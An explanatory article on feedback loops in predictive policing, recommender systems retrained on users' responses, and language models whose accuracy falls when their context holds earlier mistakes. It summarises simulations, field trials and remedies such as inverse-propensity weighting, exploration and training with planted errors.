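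These figures assume that residents of both districts report the same fraction of crimes. If residents of A report half as large a fraction as residents of B, a forecast based only on reports gives A a third of the patrols when it should get half. Patrols create no feedback in this case, so discounting the crimes they discover does not help. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which districts with low reporting got too few predicted hotspots for this reason.

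### Evidence from real patrols

PredPol mainly replied to the Oakland study that it did not forecast drug crimes. The company told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that police can enforce drug laws selectively, so data on drug crimes are not objective enough. Critics also objected that PredPol used crime reports, not arrests. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports, which the article had described in simplified terms. The choice of crime still matters because victims usually report a stolen car, but drug use seldom has a victim to report it.

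*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) describes a field trial in which PredPol's founders tested for bias. Officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a map of 20 target boxes each day. Either the algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, had chosen the boxes, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

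The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but crime there rose by about as much, and arrests per crime were the same or lower. Brantingham and colleagues point out that these results do not show whether the arrests were biased to begin with. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a loop, because each division switched at random between algorithm days and analyst days, so a crime recorded on one kind of day could influence the maps for both.

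The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent more crimes than they discover, a patrolled area produces fewer records, which lowers its predicted risk instead of raising it. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured this effect in a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the department added two types of burglary to its forecasts, which changed the boxes that officers saw. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received with boxes of similar predicted risk that they did not.

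In the 2021 version of Jabri's paper, sending a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or nearly 30 percent. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000, and there was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose too. The forecasts used both gunshot calls and most of the serious crimes, so the same patrols weakened the loop by reducing crimes and strengthened it by increasing gunshot calls. The total fell, which suggests an error opposite to the urn's, in which a box may lose its patrols because it looks safe after police have been there.

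A forecast also has no effect if officers ignore it. According to Law360 Canada, an inspector general's audit of PredPol in Los Angeles found that officers visited most of the predicted places very few times and only briefly. The department's two systems for logging these visits often differed widely, which would make it hard to discount crime counts according to patrol time.

Semsar and colleagues studied the loop under more realistic conditions by simulating 300 days of patrols using Baltimore's crime records. They compared PredPol's algorithm with two versions of hot-spot policing, the older practice of mapping where recorded crimes cluster. One version used the last month of records and the other used at least a year. Across eight settings, they varied the number of officers, the types of crime, and whether residents reported 40 percent of crimes or none.

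| Method | Settings in which patrols became more unequal across neighbourhoods |
|---|---|
| PredPol | 8 of 8 |
| Hot spots, one month of records | 6 of 8 |
| Hot spots, longer records | 3 of 8 |

Replacing the software with hot-spot maps would therefore not remove the loop. PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven of the eight settings, and usually the fairest, although its inequality tended to grow faster. The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the data included. With aggravated assaults alone, PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, while with all recorded crimes they shifted towards white ones in most settings.

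Racial gaps sometimes shrank for a while when new crimes drew patrols away from the neighbourhoods that had received most of them. This did not happen in the urn model. Real crime patterns changed over the 300 days, so the loop may not explain all of the trends. The simulation also treats police records as a complete list of crimes and leaves out deterrence, which was the larger effect in Jabri's data.

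None of these studies follows a deployed system from patrols to records to later patrols. At a National Academies workshop, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the legal scholar Rashida Richardson argued that segregation and past policing shape crime data in ways that sustain such a loop, but she did not measure one. The Markup (2021) reported that companies had not publicly released their raw data, which has left outside researchers with little data to study. PredPol, by then called Geolitica, was shutting down in 2023 and moving its customers to another company's patrol software, according to The Markup's *predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023).

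A department could measure the feedback loop by withholding a few randomly chosen flagged boxes from officers, then comparing the crimes recorded there and the software's later forecasts with those for the flagged boxes it shared with officers. It could also send some patrols to randomly chosen unflagged boxes to collect the evidence that the urn correction needs.

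## Recommenders trained on responses to their own suggestions

A recommender is software that chooses which films, products or videos to show each user, usually the ones it predicts the user will like best. Developers regularly retrain it on users' responses to those items, such as clicks, ratings or purchases, which creates a retraining loop. As in the urn model of policing, the system's earlier choices largely determine what gets recorded. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, give an example with two users. One likes drama and horror, and the other likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the recommender first shows both of them a drama. Both rate it highly, so the recommender shows them more dramas, which they also rate highly. It wrongly infers that they have the same taste. The recommender stops exploring after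 a success, whereas the two-option learner stopped after a disappointment.

In this example the recommender's estimate of the users is wrong, but their tastes stay the same. The loop could also change users' tastes, since someone who watches only dramas for a year may lose interest in science fiction. The two effects need different remedies. Showing the second user a science fiction film would correct a wrong estimate, but if the user no longer likes science fiction, the response would confirm that dramas are the right choice.

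### Users who act alike while their tastes stay the same

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) isolated the first effect by simulating 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user chose one item. Users had a good idea of what they would like, but an item's position in the list also affected their choice. The tenth item had to look 6.3 times as good as the first to be equally likely to be chosen.

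Chaney and colleagues simulated four common types of recommender and compared them with random and ideal recommendations. In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 steps in which users saw only new items in random order. In the other, they trained after ten such steps and then retrained at each of the remaining 90. They ran every simulation with ten random seeds.

The similarity between two users was the number of items both had chosen divided by the number at least one had chosen. If two users choose 50 items each and have 10 in common, their similarity is 10/90, or about 0.11. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the baseline was their overlap under ideal recommendations.

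After a single training, overlap rose slightly above this baseline and then returned to it. With repeated training, overlap rose above the baseline for all four recommenders and kept rising, without a matching gain in how much users liked what they chose. The users who lost the most enjoyment tended to overlap most with their nearest neighbour. But the single-training and repeated-training versions started with different amounts of data from random suggestions, so retraining may not explain the whole difference.

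Krauth and colleagues used a stricter control. They compared a recommender that learned from responses to its own suggestions with an identical one that learned from responses to random items. In their implementation of Chaney and colleagues' simulated world, the second recommender made users more alike than the first did, so feedback cannot explain the excess overlap there. In another simulation, based on real film ratings, feedback did make users more alike. Krauth and colleagues suggest that the recommender's built-in assumptions and the amount of data can matter more than the feedback loop.

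### Popular items and minority tastes

A recommender that favours popular items can make them more popular still. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated this with MovieLens, a dataset of about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. In each of 20 rounds, three algorithms recommended films, simulated users accepted some, and the resulting ratings went into the next round's training data.

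The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three algorithms, and the share of films that anyone was recommended fell. Mansoury and colleagues also give a formula for the growth. If the log contains D ratings, and each round adds K ratings of films that are more popular than the log's average by an amount θ, the log's average popularity rises by

θ × K/(D + K)

per round. If each MovieLens user adds one film per round, the average moves by only 0.6 percent of θ, because old ratings far outnumber new ones. After 20 rounds with a constant θ, it has moved by about 11 percent of θ. A platform that trains only on recent data would see a faster change.

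The mix of genres in users' viewing histories also changed, more for women than for men. Men had provided three quarters of the ratings, so the films they had watched dominated the recommendations, and women's histories came to resemble the original average of all users. Mansoury and colleagues say this is a change in recorded taste, not in what users actually like.

The simulation probably overstates the effect because its users accept films according to position in the list, regardless of taste. Real users can ignore a popular film at the top of the list and look for something else.

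### Why the choice of algorithm matters

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found that only some recommendation algorithms make users more alike. They started from the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories, then simulated two years of shopping, retraining the recommender every month. They varied how many purchases came from the recommender's list of 20 categories. For the other purchases, simulated customers chose among popular categories, categories they had bought from before and some unfamiliar ones.

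| Algorithm | Accuracy score before the simulation | Effect on similarity between users |
|---|---|---|
| NeuMF | 0.281 | Down by up to 33% |
| BPR | 0.237 | Moderate rise |
| SpectralCF | 0.227 | Moderate rise |
| LightGCN | 0.197 | Up by as much as 110% |
| MultiVAE | 0.173 | Large rise |
| ItemKNN | 0.154 | Slight fall |

The score is higher when the categories that users bought appear near the top of the list. Both the most and the least accurate of these six algorithms made users less alike, so accuracy alone does not explain the differences. LightGCN had such a strong effect because it recommended only the 20 most popular categories when customers bought only what it recommended.

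Individual customers spread their purchases more evenly under the recommenders, even though total demand usually became more concentrated. Suppose one customer used to buy mostly coffee and another mostly books. If both now divide their purchases among the same 20 popular categories, each buys a wider variety than before, but their purchases are nearly identical. A platform that measured only the variety of each customer's purchases would miss the concentration in total demand.

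The largest effects occurred when every purchase came from the recommender, which is unrealistic. When 80 percent of purchases did, users steadily became more alike over the two years with LightGCN but not with NeuMF. The simulation also leaves out prices and brand loyalty, which could limit how far customers follow recommendations.

### When tastes themselves change

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, study the second effect with theory and simulation. In their simplest model, each time a user sees an item, their interest in it changes from μ to

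(1 + k)μ + b

This has the same form as the loop-gain equation, with g = 1 + k. If k is positive, interest grows without limit in one direction or the other, unless it starts exactly at the balance point −b/k. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at the balance point.

Jiang and colleagues also prove results for random changes in interest. If an item keeps appearing forever, the user's interest will eventually leave any fixed range, though it could later return to a moderate level. This requires only that each showing has a chance of raising interest that is above some threshold and a chance of lowering interest that is below it. Interest will become extreme and stay that way if individual changes are also limited in size and, far from the threshold, the average change pushes interest further away by at least a fixed amount. The theorems don't establish how long any of this takes for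 real users.

In one simulation, a recommender repeatedly chose five of 100 items. The user clicked on an item with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ), where μ was the user's interest in that item. Clicking changed μ by δ, and not clicking changed it by −δ. Each item had its own δ, between −0.01 and 0.01.

Suppose δ is 0.01 and interest starts at 1, a mild preference. The chance of a click is 73 percent, so the first showing raises interest by 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27), or 0.0046, on average. Higher interest makes later clicks more likely. If interest changes by the average amount at every showing, after 500 showings it reaches about 5.1 and the chance of a click reaches 99 percent. If interest instead starts at −1, a mild dislike, the chance of a click falls from 27 percent to less than 1 percent over the same number of showings.

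Better predictions do not prevent this. A recommender with perfect estimates of the user's interests changed those interests faster than two algorithms that had to explore, and random recommendations changed them most slowly. Adding small random errors to the perfect estimates sped up the change, because the recommender then chose items whose appeal grew faster. Larger errors slowed the change. When new items kept arriving at a steady rate, the changes stopped under random recommendations and both exploring algorithms, but not under the perfect recommender, which kept recommending the same favourites.

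A poor recommendation can also look good later because it has changed the user's taste. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) models a user's taste and an item as vectors of length 1, and the user's rating as the cosine of the angle between them. Each item the user likes turns their taste towards it. Suppose the angle starts at 60 degrees, which gives a rating of 0.5, and the strength of the effect is 0.1. If the recommender keeps showing the same item, the rating rises to 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty. Developers who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the recommender had found the user's taste, even though the repeated showings had changed that taste.

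Dean and Morgenstern propose choosing a mix of items whose effects on the user's taste roughly cancel out. For instance, the recommender could alternate at random between two items, one 30 degrees to each side of that taste, so that on average the taste does not turn. They prove that a suitable mix exists when the catalogue is varied enough, and give conditions under which a recommender can work out a user's original taste from their responses.

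Boredom can weaken these loops. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly tire of very similar recommendations, although their model leaves this out. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, about half the items had a negative δ, so clicking on one made the user less interested in it. For these items, the average change pulls interest back towards zero. Boredom could also help correct a recommender's wrong estimate. If the science fiction fan gets tired of dramas and stops rating them highly, the lower ratings could lead it to recommend something else.

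### Giving rare responses more weight

Developers can correct for the recommender's choice of which items to show. The standard method is inverse-propensity weighting, which a police department could also apply to crimes found by rare patrols. For a recommender, the method weights each click by the inverse of the probability that the user would see the item, so a click on an item with a 1 percent chance of appearing counts as 100 clicks.

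Suppose a platform has 10,000 users and wants to know how many would click on a horror film. Its recommender classes 1,000 users as horror fans. It shows the film to each fan with probability 0.9 and to each of the other 9,000 users with probability 0.01. If everyone were shown the film, 80 percent of the fans and 10 percent of the others would click.

| Group | Users | Users who see the film | Clicks | Weight per click | Weighted clicks |
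|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror fans | 1,000 | 900 | 720 | 1.11 | 800 |
| Others | 9,000 | 90 | 9 | 100 | 900 |

Of the 990 people who see the film, 729 click, or 74 percent. A recommender trained on this average would greatly overestimate the film's appeal. The weighted total is 1,700 clicks from 10,000 users, which gives the correct figure of 17 percent.

Weighting removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier, because more than half of this total comes from nine clicks. If three more people in the second group click, the estimate rises from 17 to 20 percent. Its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if the platform had shown the film to 990 users chosen at random.

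It also requires every user to have some chance of seeing the film. If the recommender showed it only to fans, the platform would have no clicks from the other 9,000 users to weight. The estimate would be 800 clicks from 10,000 users, or 8 percent, less than half the true figure.

Many recommenders break this requirement by never showing a user the same item twice. Krauth and colleagues designed their method, causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL), to handle such cases. At each retraining, CAFL weights a response by the probability that the previous version of the recommender would show that item. If the item could not appear at a given step, CAFL uses the user's response from a step when it could. This works only if the user's taste has not changed between the two steps. Krauth and colleagues described an extension for changing tastes but did not test it.

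In one simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings by 9 percent, from 2.001 to 1.818. The best earlier correction reached 1.896. The test was fairly easy for a weighting method because the highest-ranked items were only ten times as likely to appear as the rest, so no response needed an extreme weight.

In the two other simulations, CAFL predicted ratings better than an uncorrected recommender, but usually not as well as one trained on responses to random items. It made users less alike in the simulation where feedback had made them more alike, but in the version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation it increased their similarity. CAFL corrects what the recommender learns from its log, but this correction does not guarantee more varied recommendations.

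Developers also need to correct for bias in the logged data when they test a recommender. Chaney and colleagues warn that data collected under one recommender make similar recommenders look better. The MovieLens ratings, for example, come from a website that recommends films by comparing users' ratings, so they may favour algorithms that work the same way. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make users less alike and improve what they got from the recommendations. They advise platforms to log their recommendations along with users' actions, because calculating the weights requires this record.

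### Reserving a place for new items

Weighting cannot supply responses that nobody has given, so some platforms also explore. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, tested this for a month on a Google recommendation platform with billions of users. For users in the treatment group, the platform reserved one place for items that were new or had received few positive responses. The usual recommender filled the other places, and it filled every place for users in the control group.

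To fill the reserved place, one model first picks 50 candidates by comparing their content with what the user has watched. The system then uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible click rate for each candidate at random and keeps the ten with the highest draws. Items with few responses have a wider range of plausible rates, which gives them more chances to be shown.

Suppose one item has 1 click from 20 showings and another has 50 clicks from 1,000, so both have an estimated click rate of 5 percent. With a typical prior, the rate drawn for the first item exceeds 7 percent almost a quarter of the time, compared with less than 1 percent of the time for the second. The platform's main ranking model then picks one of the ten finalists. Once an item has received enough responses, it leaves the reserved place and has to compete for the other places.

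An ordinary experiment that divided only the users would have underestimated the effect. If a new item became popular in the treatment group, the main recommender might start showing it to the control group. Wang and colleagues therefore gave each group its own share of the items, in proportion to its share of users, and often kept all the items from one provider in the same group.

| Measure | Change with the reserved place |
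|---|---|
| Total viewing time | −0.12% |
| Positive responses to new items | +2.52% |
| Items shown more than 1,000 times a day | +7.2% |
| Viewing time for small providers | +5.5% |

The cost was about 1.2 hours of viewing for every 1,000. Providers also uploaded more items, and this increase grew during the month.

The strongest evidence of a feedback problem was that, after leaving the reserved place, more items went on to collect between 100 and 10,000 positive responses elsewhere on the platform. The main recommender was now choosing items it would have overlooked without their initial exposure. This shows lock-in on a working platform, where the recommender overlooked items because it hadn't gathered evidence about them, and a small amount of exploration reduced it.

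The experiment did not measure whether users' tastes broadened, and a month is too short to show whether a larger choice of items eventually makes up for the lost viewing time. In *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) used offline analyses and live experiments, and linked serendipity, meaning suggestions that are both unexpected and welcome, to a better long-term experience for users. This link is a correlation, however, and may arise because users who are already satisfied are more open to surprises.

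### Evidence from real users

Field studies, several of which Barlacchi and colleagues review, have produced mixed results on whether recommenders narrow what people consume. In experiments on a retail site, Lee and Hosanagar found that recommendations increased variety for individual customers but reduced it across all customers, as in the Amazon simulation. Two studies of Spotify found that recommendations made individual users' listening less varied. The difference may come from the product, the algorithm or how the researchers measured variety.

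Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook which found that users' own choices did more than the algorithm to limit the range of political content they engaged with. Simulations often give users fewer ways to avoid recommendations than they would have in practice. In Mansoury and colleagues' simulation, users chose only from what the recommender showed them, whereas real users can search, follow a friend's suggestion or leave the site.

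Most of these studies measure what people consumed, which cannot show whether their tastes changed. Someone may listen to less jazz because they like it less or because the app stopped suggesting it. One exception in Barlacchi and colleagues' review is an experiment by Guess and colleagues that measured political attitudes directly and found no short-term effect. Another study in the review found that following chains of recommendations increased exposure to extreme content. Both findings can be true, because people can see more of something without coming to agree with it, at least in the short term.

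## Language models that see their own earlier mistakes

Each token a language model writes becomes part of the context for the next, so its errors return to it more directly than a recommender's, which return through users' responses. If the model writes that 7 × 8 is 54 early in a calculation, the later lines will start from 54 unless it corrects the mistake. The error does further harm if having a mistake in the context makes new mistakes more likely.

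### How long a model can go without a mistake

In March 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that autoregressive language models cannot be reliable over long answers. He assumed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that errors are independent. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slides described this as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

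Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the same reasoning to the steps of a task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. The number of steps at which this falls to a chosen success rate s is

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

With s = 0.5, H is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9 percent. Sinha and colleagues are optimistic because this improvement, which looks tiny on a test of single steps, makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Feasible tasks are shorter for users who need more than an even chance of success. At 99 percent accuracy per step, a model can do only about ten steps with 90 percent reliability.

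The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that the model never corrects itself. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but proposes testing it against a model in which errors can be corrected. For example, suppose a language model goes wrong at 1 percent of steps, and each later step has a 20 percent chance of putting it right. Its chance of being on track levels off at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or 95 percent. Without recovery, its chance of being on track after 500 steps is 0.7 percent. Miranda expects recovery to be most likely when an outside checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, can reject a bad step and make the model try again.

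Recovery makes the formula too pessimistic. If mistakes lead to more mistakes, however, accuracy falls during the task and the formula is too optimistic.

### Errors in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues used a simple task to test whether accuracy stays constant. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a value between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one or more of these words, adds their values to its running total and reports the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, the total after both words is 57. The model needs no plan and no knowledge beyond the dictionary, so its failures come from carrying out the steps.

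In the main tests, models got one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest gave the right total almost every time on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly only if its accuracy were about 95.5 percent or lower.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so wrong totals carried over from earlier turns cannot explain the drop. The models were nearly perfect at looking up values and at adding pairs of numbers when they did these separately, but they had trouble when they had to look up values and keep a running total at the same time.

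The decline in accuracy could have come from the growing context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with planted ones, chose what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every planted answer was correct, any decline since the first turn had to come from the context's length, and any further decline when some answers were wrong had to come from the errors.

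Both length and earlier errors had an effect. Larger models coped better with length, and with an error-free history, three models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy also fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its context. Models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes will probably contain more. Larger models are better at such prediction, which would explain why size does not help with self-conditioning.

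An earlier test posted on the forum LessWrong, *Research report incorrectness cascades corrected*, fits this explanation. A model that had answered earlier questions wrongly was more likely to get later ones wrong, and the effect was stronger when it was instructed to match the accuracy of its previous answers.

To see how self-conditioning could build up, suppose the chance of an error at each turn is 1 percent plus k times the share of errors among the earlier answers. The error rate eventually settles at 0.01/(1 − k), which is 2 percent for k = 0.5 and 10 percent for k = 0.9. Here k acts as the loop gain, and at k = 1 or above, errors would spread until nearly every answer was wrong.

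### Models that reason before they answer

Thinking models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards success at the task rather than a likely continuation of the text, and because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn more independently. In the reasoning they inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

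Sinha and colleagues prompted Gemma3 models to reason step by step, but the models still got worse when their histories contained errors. The researchers had to include the earlier reasoning in these histories because the models otherwise stopped reasoning after a few turns.

Thinking also let models do more in one turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six values at once. Its thinking counterpart, R1, could add more than 100, and GPT-5 could add 2,176.

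To see whether self-conditioning matters outside this artificial task, Sinha and colleagues read another group's notes on failed runs by language-model agents, looking for cases where the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes or misjudged its progress because of its own earlier outputs. They estimate that this happened in about 20 percent of the failed runs on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 48 percent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and 33 percent on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They caution that whether a step in these tasks is correct is partly a matter of judgement. The estimates are also based only on how the failures resemble self-conditioning, since nobody reran the tasks without the early mistakes to see whether the agent would have succeeded.

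### Defending an answer given too soon

An earlier study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), found a similar effect within single answers. It tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions such as whether 9677 is a prime number. GPT-4 answered no and gave the false justification that 13 × 745 = 9677. In a new session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

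ChatGPT and GPT-4 began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95 percent of the time. Testing whether a number is prime takes more steps than a model can do while producing a single token, so the first word was often a guess. The rest of the answer then justified the guess with false claims. When Zhang and colleagues asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of them and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. In a later version of the paper, they reported 94 percent for Llama 2 70B. These rates cover only false claims, so a model inclined to say no would also score well.

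Asking the models to think step by step delayed the answer until they had done some of the work, which reduced errors to at most 10 percent on the prime numbers and 30 percent on questions about connecting flights. But in about 95 percent of the cases where GPT-4 still got a question wrong, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. An early mistake in the reasoning can mislead the model just as answering in the first word can.

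### A wrong answer to the same question

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues reported in *Pigeonholing* (June 2026) that ten models did worse when their context contained a wrong answer to the question they were working on. The researchers asked a question, planted a wrong answer as the model's own reply, and asked the same question again, sometimes after several such rounds. In another version, the user suggested the wrong answer. Nobody told the model that the answer was wrong.

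Three commercial models took this test on 43 problems about geometric shapes:

| Model | Correct with no planted answer | After two wrong answers of its own | After one wrong suggestion from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

The seven other models were small open ones. They answered difficult science questions with four options, and after ten rounds with a planted wrong answer, 75 to 99 percent of their wrong answers were the planted one. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. The researchers had picked the planted answer at random, so it was not necessarily one the model was already likely to choose. Correct examples had a similar effect. After seeing one working solution five times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the same solution in all 50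 attempts on three of five programming problems.

The running-sum task and Nam and colleagues' test differ in what the model can copy, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the finding that thinking prevents self-conditioning. In the running-sum task, every turn requires a new total, so repeating an old answer is almost never useful. A thinking model can do the new addition whatever the earlier totals were. In Nam and colleagues' test, the planted answer is a candidate for the current question, so the model can repeat it.

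The models were different too. Nam and colleagues list a thinking budget for only one of their ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they capped it at 2,048 tokens. That model still lost 27 points, so a limited amount of thinking did not prevent the drop. They did not compare the same model with thinking on and off, so their results do not show how much thinking helps.

*Contextual Drag* (2026) provides stronger evidence that thinking is not a general cure. It tested reasoning models with failed attempts at a problem in their context. The models did worse, and their new solutions resembled the failed ones. Leading models were affected less than small open ones. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own attempts, its answers got worse.

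*Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that thinking models also wrote shorter reasoning and checked themselves less often when given a long, unrelated input. Thinking therefore seems to protect a model from its earlier mistakes when it can work out each step afresh, but less so when it starts from a failed attempt or has a lot of other material in its context.

### Removing old outputs

The most direct remedy is to remove the mistakes from the context. Sinha and colleagues let Gemma3 12B see only its most recent turns, and it kept up the task for longer as they made this window smaller. Going by Nam and colleagues' table, a fresh start without the planted answers could recover 29 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

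A short window works for the running-sum task because the last total contains everything the model needs, but it would not work for a task where an instruction from the first turn still applies at the fiftieth. A fresh start also leaves any false entries in an agent's saved notes, and the agent may read them again.

The mistake may also have changed something outside the context. Suppose a coding agent deletes the wrong file, and its harness removes that step from the context. The file is still missing, but the agent no longer has a record of why. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that earlier work on self-conditioning used planted histories with no environment, so it could not test such cases.

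### Why a model can miss its own error

Another remedy is to ask the model to check its work. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the running total at every turn. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

A model may also fail to correct an error that it is able to correct. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same error in two places. In one condition the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the false answer appears as the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. The blind spot is

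1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply)/(accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time when the error is the user's, but 20 percent when it is its own, has a blind spot of 75 percent. The average across 14 open models without thinking was 64.5 percent. These models could fix many of the errors, but often did not when the errors appeared in their own text.

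Tsui attributes this to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined, the typical answer contained none of the words, such as "wait" or "however", that often introduce a correction. Examples written by reasoning models often contained dozens. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 of these examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0 percent. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

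Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, without any training. A similar prompt in *Reasoning Shift*, which told models to check everything again, recovered some of the accuracy lost to long inputs. But *Contextual Drag* found that labelling an earlier attempt as incorrect was not enough to stop models from repeating similar errors, so a prompt can make a model check its work without making it change its approach.

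The 64.5 percent figure comes from planted errors, many of which the models could easily correct. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers, then presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of these, and the rest may have been beyond their ability. A model that checks its own work can thus fail because the error is in its own text, or because it lacks the knowledge that would have prevented the error.

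A fresh session helps mainly with the first problem, since it would not give the model any knowledge it lacks. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a new session, so that its earlier output arrives as outside text, but does not measure whether this removes the blind spot. The high detection rates in Zhang and colleagues' study suggest that a check works better on one small claim, such as whether 13 divides 9677, than on a whole answer.

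Presenting an error as someone else's has its own risk, because models may defer to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 16 points after one wrong suggestion from the user but only 5 after two wrong answers of its own. Passing work to other agents can also make an error harder to detect. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, researchers planted false figures in a financial analysis that passed through four agents. As the agents turned the figures into calculations and then into prose, the share that GPT-4o detected fell from 72.0 percent at the first stage to 50.9 percent at the last.

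### Training on contexts that contain errors

Developers can also train models to answer well despite errors in the context. Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning, planting wrong answers in the training conversations and rewarding the model for giving the right answer. Averaged over models and tasks, accuracy was 43 percent higher in relative terms than with ordinary reinforcement learning when the planted mistakes were the model's own, and 60 percent higher when they were the user's.

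The table gives results for SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations that was not part of the training:

| Model | No planted mistakes, before training | Three planted mistakes, before training | Three planted mistakes, ordinary training | Three planted mistakes, training with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70.0% | 55.6% | 55.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 43.4% | 36.2% | 45.5% | 61.8% |
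| Qwen3-4B | 61.9% | 54.8% | 54.4% | 62.5% |

The benefit was much smaller when the models had to recover from their own mistakes. Nam and colleagues let each model try a question three times, with its earlier attempts in the context and no feedback. Training with planted errors beat ordinary training by 8 points in one of six comparisons and by no more than 2 points in the others. The likely reason is that a model's own errors occur mostly on questions it finds hard, and training it to ignore a wrong answer does not teach it the right one. Planted errors, by contrast, can make it miss questions it would otherwise get right.

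A teacher can supply the right action in situations caused by the model's own mistakes, as an expert does for a car trained with DAgger. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to agents that fix software bugs. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a coding model with 30 billion. As in some versions for cars, the teacher also acts in the student's place on a random share of turns, which shrinks during training.

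Early in training, the teacher's turns let the task continue when a weak student would get stuck. Because the teacher is a model, it can supply the right action at every turn, which spares a human expert much of the work that DAgger requires.

Li and colleagues compared several kinds of training on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs:

| Training | Solved by 4B student | Solved by 8B student |
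|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
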